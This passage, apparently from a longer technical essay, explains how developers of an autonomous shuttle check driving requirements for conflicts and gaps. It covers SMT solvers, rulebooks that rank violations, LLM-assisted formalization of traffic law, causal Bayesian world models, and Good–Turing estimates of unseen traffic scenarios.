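A van parked for the afternoon leaves 2.6 m between its side and a solid line in the middle of the road. The shuttle is 2.1 m wide, so it can pass within its lane with at most 0.5 m to spare. It can meet R5 and R6 by waiting, R5 and R7 by crossing the line, and R6 and R7 by passing within its lane. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but the shuttle cannot meet all three.

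A set of 100 requirements contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the requirements in any pair or group could conflict in any of infinitely many traffic situations. No reviewer could check them all, but software can prove statements about many situations at once.

### How a solver covers infinitely many situations

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values that make every formula in a set true. The formulas can combine arithmetic with statements that are either true or false. For the van, let "passes" mean that the shuttle gets past within 60 s. Let c be the shuttle's clearance from the van in metres, and let x be how far the shuttle extends over the line, negative if it stays inside.

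| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| **World model** | if passes, then c = 0.5 + x |
| **R5** | if passes, then c ≥ 1 |
| **R6** | x ≤ 0 |
| **R7** | passes |

R7 makes "passes" true, so the first two formulas apply. Together they give x ≥ 0.5, which contradicts x ≤ 0. The shuttle could take infinitely many positions across the road, and this calculation rules out all of them. The solver reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable, and it can also return an "unsat core", a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. Here the core contains all four. If the developers drop R6, the solver instead returns a solution they can inspect, such as x = 0.5 and c = 1. On harder problems, the solver may run out of time and return "unknown".

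Many requirements concern events over time. For these, engineers use bounded model checking, which gives the solver a separate copy of every variable for each time step:

I(X₀) ∧ T(X₀, X₁) ∧ … ∧ T(Xₙ₋₁, Xₙ) ∧ F(Xₙ)

The symbol ∧ means "and". I describes the possible starting states, T the possible changes from one step to the next, and F the final states of interest. A solution is a complete course of events with n steps. If no solution exists, engineers have ruled out only courses of that length, unless they show separately that longer ones make no difference.

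Every result also depends on the world model. Suppose the developers let the width of the gap vary, and the solver proves that the shuttle can always meet R5, R6 and R7 if the gap is at least 3.1 m. That proof assumes the shuttle is 2.1 m wide. If the shuttle's mirrors add 15 cm on each side, it needs 3.4 m, and a gap of 3.2 m will cause the conflict that the proof seemed to rule out.

### Becker's method for highway rules

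Becker applied these techniques to Traffic Sequence Charts, a formal language in which engineers draw traffic situations instead of writing formulas. A chart for a requirement shows what happened beforehand, the situation in which the rule applies, and what the car must do in it. Software translates each drawing into inequalities. For example, a drawing of one car more than 5 m behind another becomes the condition that the position of the leading car's rear minus the position of the following car's front exceeds 5 m. The world model adds limits on how sharply a car can steer and how fast it can accelerate sideways.

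For each group of rules, the method checks whether they can all apply at the same time and, if so, whether the car can obey them all. If the car cannot, the rules conflict.

Calculating every possible movement of the cars exactly would take too long, so Becker uses two approximate tests. The strict test considers only paths made of smooth curves that respect the limits on steering and acceleration. It can miss some possible paths, but a car could drive any path it finds, so finding one shows that a course of events is possible. The lenient test checks the drawn situations only at the beginning and end of each time step and ignores most limits on movement in between. It accepts some paths that no car could drive, but every real path passes it, so if no path passes, the course of events is impossible.

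| Question | Test | Result needed to report a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the rules apply together?** | Strict | The solver finds a path, so a car could get into this situation |
| **Can the car obey them all?** | Lenient | The solver finds no path, so no car could obey them |

If the tests were swapped, the method could raise false alarms, because the lenient test might find a situation that no car could get into and the strict test might miss a way to obey the rules.

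However, the method can miss conflicts. It would probably miss the one between R1 and R2, which depends on how far the shuttle travels while braking, because the lenient test does not enforce the link between braking and distance. Becker accepts this limitation because the aim is to find real conflicts, not to certify that a set of rules is consistent.

Becker tested the method on nine highway rules that another researcher had already formalized, to avoid choosing an example that suited it. The analysis combines each rule with every possible selection of the other eight, which gives 9 × 2⁸ = 2,304 cases. Most of them did not need the solver. For example, if two rules can never apply together, no larger group containing both can either. The solver handled 467 cases, none with a group of more than three rules, and the whole analysis took about 80 seconds on a laptop.

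The analysis found that the rule to stay in the right-hand lane conflicted with two rules about changing lanes. Those two also conflicted with each other because of how Becker had drawn one of them. That rule was meant to forbid overtaking on the right except from an acceleration lane, but the chart treated overtaking on the right as the situation in which the rule applied and being on an acceleration lane as the required behavior.

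Drivers change lanes legally, so these conflicts show faults in the formalized rules, not necessarily in the law. The conflicts are real because no car in the world model could obey the rules as formalized. Finding them is useful because a developer who built a car to follow those rules would build in the same faults.

Becker's earlier method compared charts in pairs, so it would have missed a conflict like the one between R5, R6 and R7. It also used a lenient test for both questions and could therefore report conflicts that no car would ever encounter.

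Gacek and colleagues made the opposite choice for realizability and accepted some false alarms. An exact check has to find a response to every possible input at every step, which is too hard for solvers even in small cases. They instead check whether every permitted sequence of n steps can be extended by one more. This can flag a dead end that a well-designed system would never reach. For example, a shuttle that must never stop on a railway crossing would have to stop there if it drove onto one when the road beyond was blocked, but a well-designed shuttle would wait before the crossing. Gacek and colleagues found no false alarms in their own case studies.

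### Requirements for a robot that helps people dress

Someone has to turn written requirements into formulas before running any of these checks. For the dressing robot, Chakraborty and colleagues turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct formal ones, written in a restricted form of English that NASA's requirements tool FRET translates into logic.

The number of requirements fell because some from different hazards described the same behaviour. Others had to be split. One, which required the robot to track the user's position, warn the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, became three. Vague phrases had to be replaced with numbers, so corrective action "in a timely manner" became action within 30 s, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The work took ten weeks, including about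 ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. A solver can check whether the 30 s limit conflicts with another requirement, but not whether 30 s is soon enough for the person being dressed.

FRET divides requirements into connected groups before checking whether a system could meet them. Among the safety requirements, the checking software crashed on one group and timed out on two, so nobody knows whether those three are realizable. Four more groups failed because assumptions about the robot's initial state were missing. A checker has to allow for anything the assumptions do not exclude, and that could be a garment that is both missing and already on the user. These four failures therefore do not show that the robot's behaviour would be contradictory in practice.

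The conflict over confirming commands is more substantial, though also uncertain. The requirement to confirm immediately clashes with the requirements to use more than one form of input first, but the latter need only hold with a probability above 0.9. The checker treated the requirements as if they applied every time, so it may have reported a conflict that the robot could avoid by using the permitted exceptions.

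Chakraborty and colleagues did not report the effect of the proposed fix. It requires the robot to use more than one form of input before confirming an ambiguous or risky command, so a robot that never confirmed anything would satisfy it. The original requirement at least required the robot to ask. A deadline for the confirmation could restore that protection, but the developers would then have to check the deadline against the other requirements.

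### Choosing the least serious violation

Developers can remove some conflicts by rewriting requirements, but a vehicle may still face situations where it must break one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible outcome a score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A rule about speed might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule about collisions might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies.

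The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B, A violates some higher-ranked rule less than B. The table adapts one of Censi and colleagues' examples to the parked van.

| Option | R7: blocked | R5: clearance missing | R6: distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait behind the van** | yes | 0 | 0 |
| **Pass within the lane** | no | 0.5 m | 0 |
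| **Cross the line** | no | 0 | 0.5 m |

Suppose R1, about people in the path, ranks above everything, and R7 ranks above R5 and R6. Waiting indefinitely is therefore the worst option. The shuttle crosses the line if R5 ranks above R6 and squeezes past the van if R6 ranks above R5. When a cyclist approaches in the other lane, the shuttle can let the cyclist pass before crossing, because R7 allows it to wait for up to 60 s. Censi and colleagues planned routes past a stationary vehicle with both rankings. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first and stayed in its lane when lane-keeping did.

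If nobody has ranked R5 against R6, both ways of passing are better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a regulator can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Two companies could then follow the same rulebook but build shuttles that pass the van differently. Each company still has to complete the ranking before its software plans a route, or the software might choose arbitrarily and could switch choices halfway past the van. Developers can also give two rules equal rank and combine them into one weighted score, so that a large gain in clearance can justify a small incursion over the line.

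Even when the requirements are clearly ranked, it matters whether violations are scored by seriousness. Suppose someone steps out 5 m ahead of the shuttle at 25 km/h, too close for it to stop. Braking at R2's limit of 2.5 m/s² reduces the impact speed to about 23 km/h, and braking at 6 m/s² reduces it to about 20 km/h. If R1 can only pass or fail, both options fail it equally, so the choice depends on R2 and the shuttle brakes gently. If R1 is scored by impact energy, the shuttle brakes hard. Uber's test car lacked a requirement of this kind when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

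A rulebook never becomes contradictory, because it ranks outcomes rather than forbidding any. Adding a rule can still change how the vehicle behaves. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule at the bottom of the ranking leaves all existing preferences intact, but this is not guaranteed for a rule placed higher up. R4, the rule against moving the shuttle while a person is under it, belongs near the top. Developers who discovered it late would have to re-examine decisions they had already settled.

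### Who sets the priorities

A complete ranking can still be a bad one. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planning software registered two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle there more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding collisions that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

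The second rulebook accepts a faster collision in order to avoid blame. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, but a consistency check would not detect the problem. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so they proposed ranking about a dozen groups of rules instead of individual rules.

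Strict priority also has an awkward consequence when the vehicle is uncertain about its surroundings. Suppose a faint radar echo means that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a person ahead. If R1 always outranks R2, even this tiny risk justifies throwing passengers to the floor. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses this by giving each rule a threshold. If ρ is the estimated risk of violating a rule and γ is the threshold, the rule's score is

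max(ρ − γ, 0)

Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, and the choice between plans then depends on lower-ranked rules. The method also accounts for how people react to the vehicle, since a pedestrian is more likely to cross in front of a car that slows down. Developers can use it to compare plans before the vehicle carries them out, whereas they could only use the original rulebooks to evaluate what had already happened. But someone has to choose each threshold, and one that is too high would let the shuttle ignore real people.

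Priorities may also depend on circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may outrank staying on the correct side of the road. Developers have to describe when each such exception applies, so they again have to list some situations. Waymo's failures at school buses show what can happen when a priority is wrong or missing in one of these situations.

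A ranking works best as a last resort. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a traffic sign beyond which overtaking breaks a rule. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead doesn't detect the problem until it is too late for the car to finish overtaking or drop back. The planner can then use the ranking to choose the least serious violation, but a planner that looked further ahead would not have started to overtake.

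### Traffic law as logic

Whether the shuttle may cross the line to pass the van is also a legal question. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) collected 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines. One rule allows drivers to cross the line only in exceptional cases, and another forbids crossing it to get past a vehicle that is waiting to turn left. Neither settles the case of a parked van, so a court could disagree with developers who ranked clearance above lane-keeping.

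Some of the rules conflict if a computer interprets them literally. One rule forbids any part of a vehicle or its cargo from extending over a solid centre line. Another allows properly stowed cargo to do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A lawyer reads the second rule as an exception to the first, but a solver must be given a formula that states which one takes precedence.

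Researchers usually formalize such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, a 2026 paper on choosing the least serious violation, cites formal versions of the rules for motorways, junctions and shipping. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a scheme that expresses each traffic rule as a basic rule with layers of exceptions. If a car breaks the basic rule to avoid an accident, the software can record whether an exception permitted the violation.

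Formalization also forces developers to settle what the law leaves open. German law requires drivers to keep a distance generally large enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The formal version in *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by language models, needs a number for how hard each vehicle can brake, and it assumes the one in front can brake harder. The law gives no such figures, and its word "generally" allows exceptions that a formula has to spell out or omit. A car can therefore satisfy the formula and still break the law, or the reverse.

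A rule can be stated formally and still check nothing. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 ranked rules for judging a vehicle's behaviour, but the entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the software never counts as violated, however the vehicle drives.

### Language models as translators

Formalizing requirements by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate their 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It translated 60% correctly when given examples and the original wording, and 55% when given simplified English. It did best, at 75%, when the prompt had it first identify who must do what, describe the scene and supply unstated facts, such as that a solid line separates two lanes.

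Some errors were small but consequential. One translation described a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left as a lane for traffic doing both at once. All three methods failed on a rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. An instruction to stop until the light turns green tended to become a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. The translations also did not consistently state which of two conflicting rules takes precedence, which a developer needs to know to resolve the conflict.

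The test was small and covered only one road marking, and newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1. An earlier system, TR2MTL, had a similar accuracy with GPT-4, about 73%, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). At these error rates, at least five of 20 formulas would be wrong, and a solver that used them could report false conflicts and miss real ones.

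Developers can use a solver to catch some of these errors. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. An SMT solver then found 12 requirements whose five translations did not always agree. Two requirements, for example, gave limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, and the translations disagreed about which one applied at exactly 200. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all its translations matched. Agreement shows only that the model now translates a requirement consistently, so a person still has to confirm that the translation is correct.

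Hall and Eiers also used the solver to look for contradictions, redundant requirements, and requirements that nothing could trigger or violate. The check for requirements that can't be violated would catch placeholder rules like those for turn signals. The 64 requirements were consistent, but two appeared redundant. One told the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein fell below a limit. Another stated that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so under the formulas the alarm would never be needed. A developer who deleted the alarm requirement for that reason would be relying on the pressure never falling below the limit. The statement about pressure may be a domain assumption rather than a requirement, and the alarm protects the patient when that assumption is false.

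Language models make more mistakes when they reason about requirements without a solver. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given state. The model eventually answered 55% correctly when it could retry without feedback, and 98.5% when the solver showed it a counterexample after each wrong answer. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with an SMT solver, did better than ChatGPT alone at finding conflicts between requirements. It found 80% of the conflicts in a test and raised no false alarms.

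A requirement can also be wrong without contradicting any other requirement. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and replaced the originals with them one at a time. The original set required disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33 °C, and one faulty version required the opposite. All 64 altered sets remained consistent, so the search for contradictions found none of the faults. Comparing each faulty requirement with its original revealed 63 of the faults, but developers writing a requirement for the first time have no correct original to compare it with.

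## Causal and probabilistic models of the environment

An ODD written as a list may include heavy rain, wet roads and poor visibility as separate entries. The list does not record that rain makes the road slippery, that a slippery road lengthens braking, or that rain also shortens the distance at which a camera can detect a person. Engineers know this, but unless someone writes it down, neither a reviewer nor a solver can check whether the requirements account for it. Several research groups therefore model the environment as causes and effects.

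*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) compares this with learning to drive. (Tjark Koopmann is not the Koopman who analysed the Cruise crash.) An instructor warns that a wet road is dangerous, explains that it reduces grip, and tells the learner to slow down. The explanation lets the learner apply the rule on roads the instructor never mentioned. A rule without an explanation, such as always staying 5 m from other road users, may reduce danger on average. But it doesn't help a car sliding on an empty icy road, and it keeps the car needlessly far from parked vehicles.

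### A causal graph for the shuttle

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and contains no loops. A small one for the shuttle has three chains:

- rain → friction → stopping distance
- rain → visibility → detection distance
- speed → stopping distance

The detection distance is how far away a person is when the software first reports them. The shuttle hits a person standing in its path if its stopping distance is longer than its detection distance. Friction affects the stopping distance because the hardest braking a level road allows is the coefficient of friction times 9.8 m/s². Koopmann and colleagues count friction as reduced at a coefficient of 0.4 or less, which limits braking to 3.9 m/s².

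Suppose it rains heavily during 4% of the shuttle's operating hours, and the developers have estimated these probabilities:

| | In heavy rain | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Friction coefficient falls to 0.4** | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| **Detection distance falls from 30 m to 8 m** | 0.2 | 0.001 |

One way to reconcile R1, about stopping for people, with R2, about gentle braking, was to put up fences so that nobody could enter the path less than 13.1 m ahead of the shuttle. On a dry day this nearly always works. In heavy rain, the shuttle may detect a person only at 8 m, even though they have been standing in the road since it was 20 m away. It then has to brake harder than R2 allows to stop in time, so the two requirements conflict again even though the fences are intact and the assumption about pedestrians still holds.

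Giving R1 precedence over R2 would solve this on a road with good grip. The chain through friction shows why it is not enough. Even if the shuttle brakes as hard as the slippery road allows, at 3.9 m/s², it hits the person at about 13 km/h. It needed to be travelling more slowly before it detected anyone, and no requirement says so. The developers could add one:

- R8: the shuttle shall not travel faster than a speed from which it can stop within its current detection distance, on the current surface and within R2's limit.

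At a detection distance of 8 m, R8 limits the shuttle to 18.7 km/h. It can then stop in time with gentle braking, even on the slippery road.

The graph also affects the developers' estimate of how often the problem occurs. In heavy rain, reduced friction and late detection coincide 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of the time, or about one operating hour in 500 overall. Developers working from a list might treat the two as unrelated and multiply their overall frequencies, about 2% and 0.9%. They would get one hour in 5,700, an underestimate by a factor of 11, because they overlooked heavy rain as a common cause.

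With a finite graph, reviewers can follow every path from a condition to a collision and look for a requirement that deals with it. An experienced analyst might still have written R8 without drawing a graph. Koopmann and colleagues distinguish measures that make a dangerous condition rarer from measures that weaken its effects. Suspending the service in heavy rain would be of the first kind, and R8 is of the second. If every path has an adequate measure, the requirements are complete relative to the graph.

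### Observing a condition and changing it

Developers write requirements to change something, so they need to know what effects the change will have. Statistics from test drives can mislead them. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives the example of a camera-based detector that misses 5.5% of objects overall but only 4.8% of brightly lit ones, which suggests that software should brighten every image.

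The weather affects both the light and the difficulty of detection, however. The table follows from the probabilities in their example.

| Weather | Share of all cases | Share of bright cases | Objects missed when bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun** | 60% | 82.5% | 4% |
| **Rain** | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| **Snow** | 10% | 2.5% | 10.5% |

Bright cases come mostly from sunny days, when the detector does well anyway. Making everything bright would not change the weather, so the right calculation weights the last column by the share of all cases:

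P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

The "do" marks an intervention, in a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In general, if W stands for the direct causes of X,

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, W = w) × P(W = w)

where the sum runs over all values w. The formula lets engineers estimate the effect of a change from recorded data without making the change, provided that the graph is right and they have measured W.

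Always-bright images would therefore be worse than the status quo, while medium brightness would reduce misses to 5.1%. Gansch and colleagues also modelled two less drastic image filters. One, based on the correlation, raised misses from 5.5% to 5.66%, and the other, based on the causal calculation, lowered them to 5.39%. These differences are small and the data are illustrative, but a developer who relied on the correlation would have written a requirement that made the detector worse.

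A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table for every variable. Gansch and colleagues propose such networks as an alternative to fault trees, in which engineers normally have to treat the basic causes of a failure as independent. Their second example has two redundant sensors. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and makes the second less reliable. Based on correlation alone, eliminating hidden objects would appear to cut missed detections by about 60%. The causal calculation gives 49%. The correlation overstates the benefit because unobstructed views tend to occur in light traffic, which also helps the second sensor. About 82% of the harm from dense traffic comes through the second sensor alone, so a new requirement would achieve the most there. These figures are also illustrative, and Gansch and colleagues say the next step is validation with real data.

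### Structural causal world models

Some links in a graph are known well enough for an equation to replace the probability table. The shuttle's stopping distance is one, and the earlier formula for it only needs a braking rate that depends on friction:

d = vρ + v² / 2b, where b is the smaller of 2.5 and 9.8μ

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, and the 2.5 comes from R2. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, each giving a variable in terms of its direct causes and a random term for all other influences.

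*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) builds on this to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Its model covers the environment and the system's internal state, whereas *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) used a causal model to organise the safety argument. The 2026 model combines causal dependencies with logical constraints and probabilities in a form that software can check. For the shuttle, R2 would be a constraint, the chance of late detection in rain would be a probability, and the equation for d would be a causal dependency. A solver could then search for combinations of rain and speed in which no permitted braking is enough.

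Zou and colleagues intend the method for any safety-critical field and present it as a means of closing the semantic gap. They illustrate it on automated driving, where they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. Such examples show that engineers can use the method. Testing whether it reveals requirements that an ordinary hazard analysis would miss would require applying both to the same system and comparing the results.

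AI researchers mostly use "world model" to mean a model that a system learns from data to predict how its surroundings will change. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, whereas a safety argument requires knowing what happens when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Safety constraints and operating assumptions also tend to sit outside the learned model, where nobody can check them against its predictions. Yu (2026), in the review *Towards Safe World Models*, likewise concludes that accurate predictions do not establish safety, since errors in memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

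### Estimating safety during operation

R8 refers to the current detection distance, which the shuttle cannot measure on an empty road. The shuttle has to infer this distance from conditions it can measure, such as rain and light. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a way to do this for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a free space.

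The method starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object, and traces the events that lead to it. It then attaches measurable conditions to each event. Detection depends on rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, while braking depends on speed and the road surface. These conditions become the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), so each attribute has a documented connection to a hazard. The same conditions are inputs to a Bayesian network, which uses live measurements as the car drives to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

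The ODD also needs limits for each attribute. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by training decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, on simulated drives. Some of the published rules are odd. For example, one puts the car outside its ODD at small sun angles if its headlights are brighter than about 60 lux, but not if they are dimmer. Bright headlights may have caused glare, or they may just have coincided with other difficulties in the simulations. A decision tree records only the association, so the developers would need a causal analysis to know whether requiring dimmer headlights would help.

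Two of the rules, as printed, also contradict each other. In some conditions with little rain, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h and another accepts speeds above about 57 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h would then be both inside and outside its ODD. Limits learned from data evidently need the same consistency checks as limits written by people.

Probabilistic models can also help developers decide which conditions need attention first. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds a model for each combination of ODD values, called a situation, and calculates how far the system would fall short of its requirements in it. If the requirement is a success probability of at least 0.96, a situation where the system meets it scores zero, and the score rises as the probability falls further below 0.96. The aim is a controller that meets the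 requirements and is unlikely to lead the system into high-scoring situations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to extend this approach to AI systems in general. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a discussion with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, describes its three parts. A world model predicts quantitatively how the system will affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system's proposed actions lead to acceptable outcomes. Supporters want AI systems to be engineered for safety as bridges and power plants are, with explicit assumptions and tolerances.

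Checking a system's proposed actions against a world model and a safety specification is close to Zave and Jackson's relation K, S ⊢ R, in which domain assumptions K and a specification S together entail the requirements R. The world model corresponds to K, the proposed actions to S, and the safety specification to R. The verifier checks whether R follows from K and S, but with some probability instead of certainty.

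The shuttle's safety specification might allow at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a person standing in its path. Suppose R1 takes precedence over R2, the brakes can reach 6 m/s² on a good surface, and the driving software proposes 25 km/h in heavy rain. At that speed, the shuttle fails to stop in time only if friction is reduced and detection is late, which has a probability of 5%, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It accepts 18.7 km/h because the shuttle can always stop in time at that speed in this model. But the coefficient of friction on a real street could be 0.1, and the verifier would still accept 18.7 km/h if the model contained no value below 0.4.

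### The model must be complete too

Developers model the environment to argue that their requirements are complete. The main objection to all these methods is that this argument then depends on whether the model is complete, which leads to the same regress that Meyer described for specifications.

More data may not reveal a missing requirement. Developers calibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities until they match observed frequencies, but *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) states, "A hazard outside the represented hypothesis space cannot be recovered by better calibration." The shuttle's graph has no variable for a person's posture, so after a million hours of recordings, the developers might know precisely how often rain delays detection and still have no requirement for someone lying in the road. Adding a variable for "other causes"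 and giving it a probability would not tell them what requirement to write.

Choosing the variables is the hard part of building a causal model, and it has to be done before the mathematics of causation can be applied. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) points out that structural causal models presuppose a sufficient set of variables and stable relationships between them.

Developers also leave things out on purpose. Koopmann and colleagues limit their friction graph to curves and junctions with no roadworks and no other vehicle that affects the car's behaviour. They acknowledge that such restrictions simplify a graph but reduce its coverage. Adding other vehicles would probably create loops in the graph, since each driver reacts to the others, and the model would then have to represent time explicitly. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to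 Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) addresses both time and interaction, but a model that can represent more vehicles still represents only the kinds of behaviour its developers have described.

The objection is correct, and it rules out using a causal model to prove absolute completeness. It applies equally to ODD lists, hazard lists and every other reference, so it is not a reason to prefer those. A causal model has an advantage over them because people and data can contradict it in more ways.

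People can dispute a causal graph because a missing arrow is a definite claim. The shuttle's graph has no arrow from rain to pedestrians' appearance or behavior, which implies that rain affects neither. A reviewer could object that people in the rain run and carry umbrellas, which may hide their outline from the detector. People can't dispute a list containing "rain" and "pedestrians" in this way, because it doesn't state how the two are related.

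Data can contradict the causal graph because it has consequences that nobody put in deliberately. If rain is the only common cause of reduced friction and late detection, the two should be unrelated within hours of heavy rain. In 1,000 such hours, the developers would expect both to occur in about 50. If the shuttle's records show both in 120, the graph is probably missing a common cause, perhaps wind that blows wet leaves onto the road and the camera. The developers would have evidence of the omission even if nobody had thought of leaves. Koopmann and colleagues describe the general form of this check, the Markov condition, under which a variable should be independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed.

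They also show why developers should compare the relationships between variables and not just overall frequencies. In a small constructed example, they treated one model as reality and another as an expert's attempt to describe it. Heavy rain was equally common in both models but had different causes, so comparing its frequency revealed no error, while comparing how the variables depended on one another did.

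A graph can pass such checks and still be wrong. Gansch and colleagues note that a correlation between brightness and detection fits an arrow in either direction, so a developer cannot determine from such data which is the cause. An experiment could reveal the direction, but Koopmann and colleagues point out that nobody could justify making black ice on a public road to measure its effects.

The checks also work best for causes that affect several recorded variables. A person lying in the road delays detection but does not affect friction, so such cases would not produce surprising coincidences. They would only make late detection slightly more common, and if nobody lay in the road while the shuttle was recording, the data would not include them at all. Ma and colleagues therefore want a system to expose the limits of its model and check its critical assumptions as it operates. When the evidence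 for an action is insufficient, the system should look for more, wait or abandon the manoeuvre. This helps only when the system can detect that its evidence is weak, as in heavy rain.

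## Estimating and finding what the requirements still miss

The shuttle's developers cannot list the situations they have not thought of, but they can estimate how often the shuttle will meet one. Suppose they record every encounter with another road user and sort the encounters into types, such as "adult crosses from the left" or "cyclist overtakes". After 10,000 encounters, 25 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type nobody has seen yet:

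types seen once / all encounters = 25 / 10,000 = 0.25%

At 1,000 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet about 2.5 surprises a day.

This works because an encounter taken out of the records at random and treated as the next one would look new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the records, which is true of 25 of the 10,000 encounters. The calculation is attractive in an open context because it can be done without knowing what the unseen types are or how many there are.

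Developers can also plot the number of distinct types against the number of encounters and stop recording when the curve levels off, or saturates. The Good–Turing estimate is roughly the slope at the end of that curve. A slope of 0.25% looks flat on most charts, even though the shuttle still encounters two or three new types a day.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent draws from a mixture that does not change, but real encounters come in clusters. If 30 children in carnival costumes cross the road together, an unusual type enters the records 30 times at once, so it no longer counts as seen once and the estimate is too low. The estimate also depends on someone noticing that an encounter is new. If the detector classifies a person as a bush, that person never enters the records as a road user.

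Changes in the street cause larger errors. If the city licenses rental scooters in April, an estimate based on winter records is wrong from the first morning because those records contain none. The developers could use only recent records, but these contain fewer encounters and give a less precise estimate. The estimate also ignores severity. A pedestrian carrying a cello and a pedestrian lying in the road each count as one new type, though only the second is likely to need a new requirement.

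### Counting scenario types in recorded traffic

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked when developers can stop looking for new types of traffic scenario. They used the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random football pictures a collector needs to complete a set. They added an imaginary undiscovered scenario type, with a chosen probability, to the known types. They then simulated random draws until every type had appeared, and repeated the simulation many times.

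One experiment with 45 types of motorway scenario gave an imaginary type a probability of 0.0001. In 99% of simulations, 46,561 recorded scenarios were enough to include that type. Developers with 50,000 recorded scenarios could therefore be fairly confident that they had not missed a type that common. They would need 512,982 for a type ten times rarer.

A short calculation gives almost the same answer for the more common type. The chance of missing a type with probability p in N independent draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 1% when N is about 4.6/p, or 46,000 draws for p = 1/10,000. This result limits how common any single missing type can be, but not how common all the missing types are together. A street with 25,000 unseen types, each making up one encounter in 10 million, would easily pass the test, yet one encounter in 400 would involve an unseen type. The Good–Turing estimate covers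 that combined frequency, so developers should calculate it as well as the limit for a single type.

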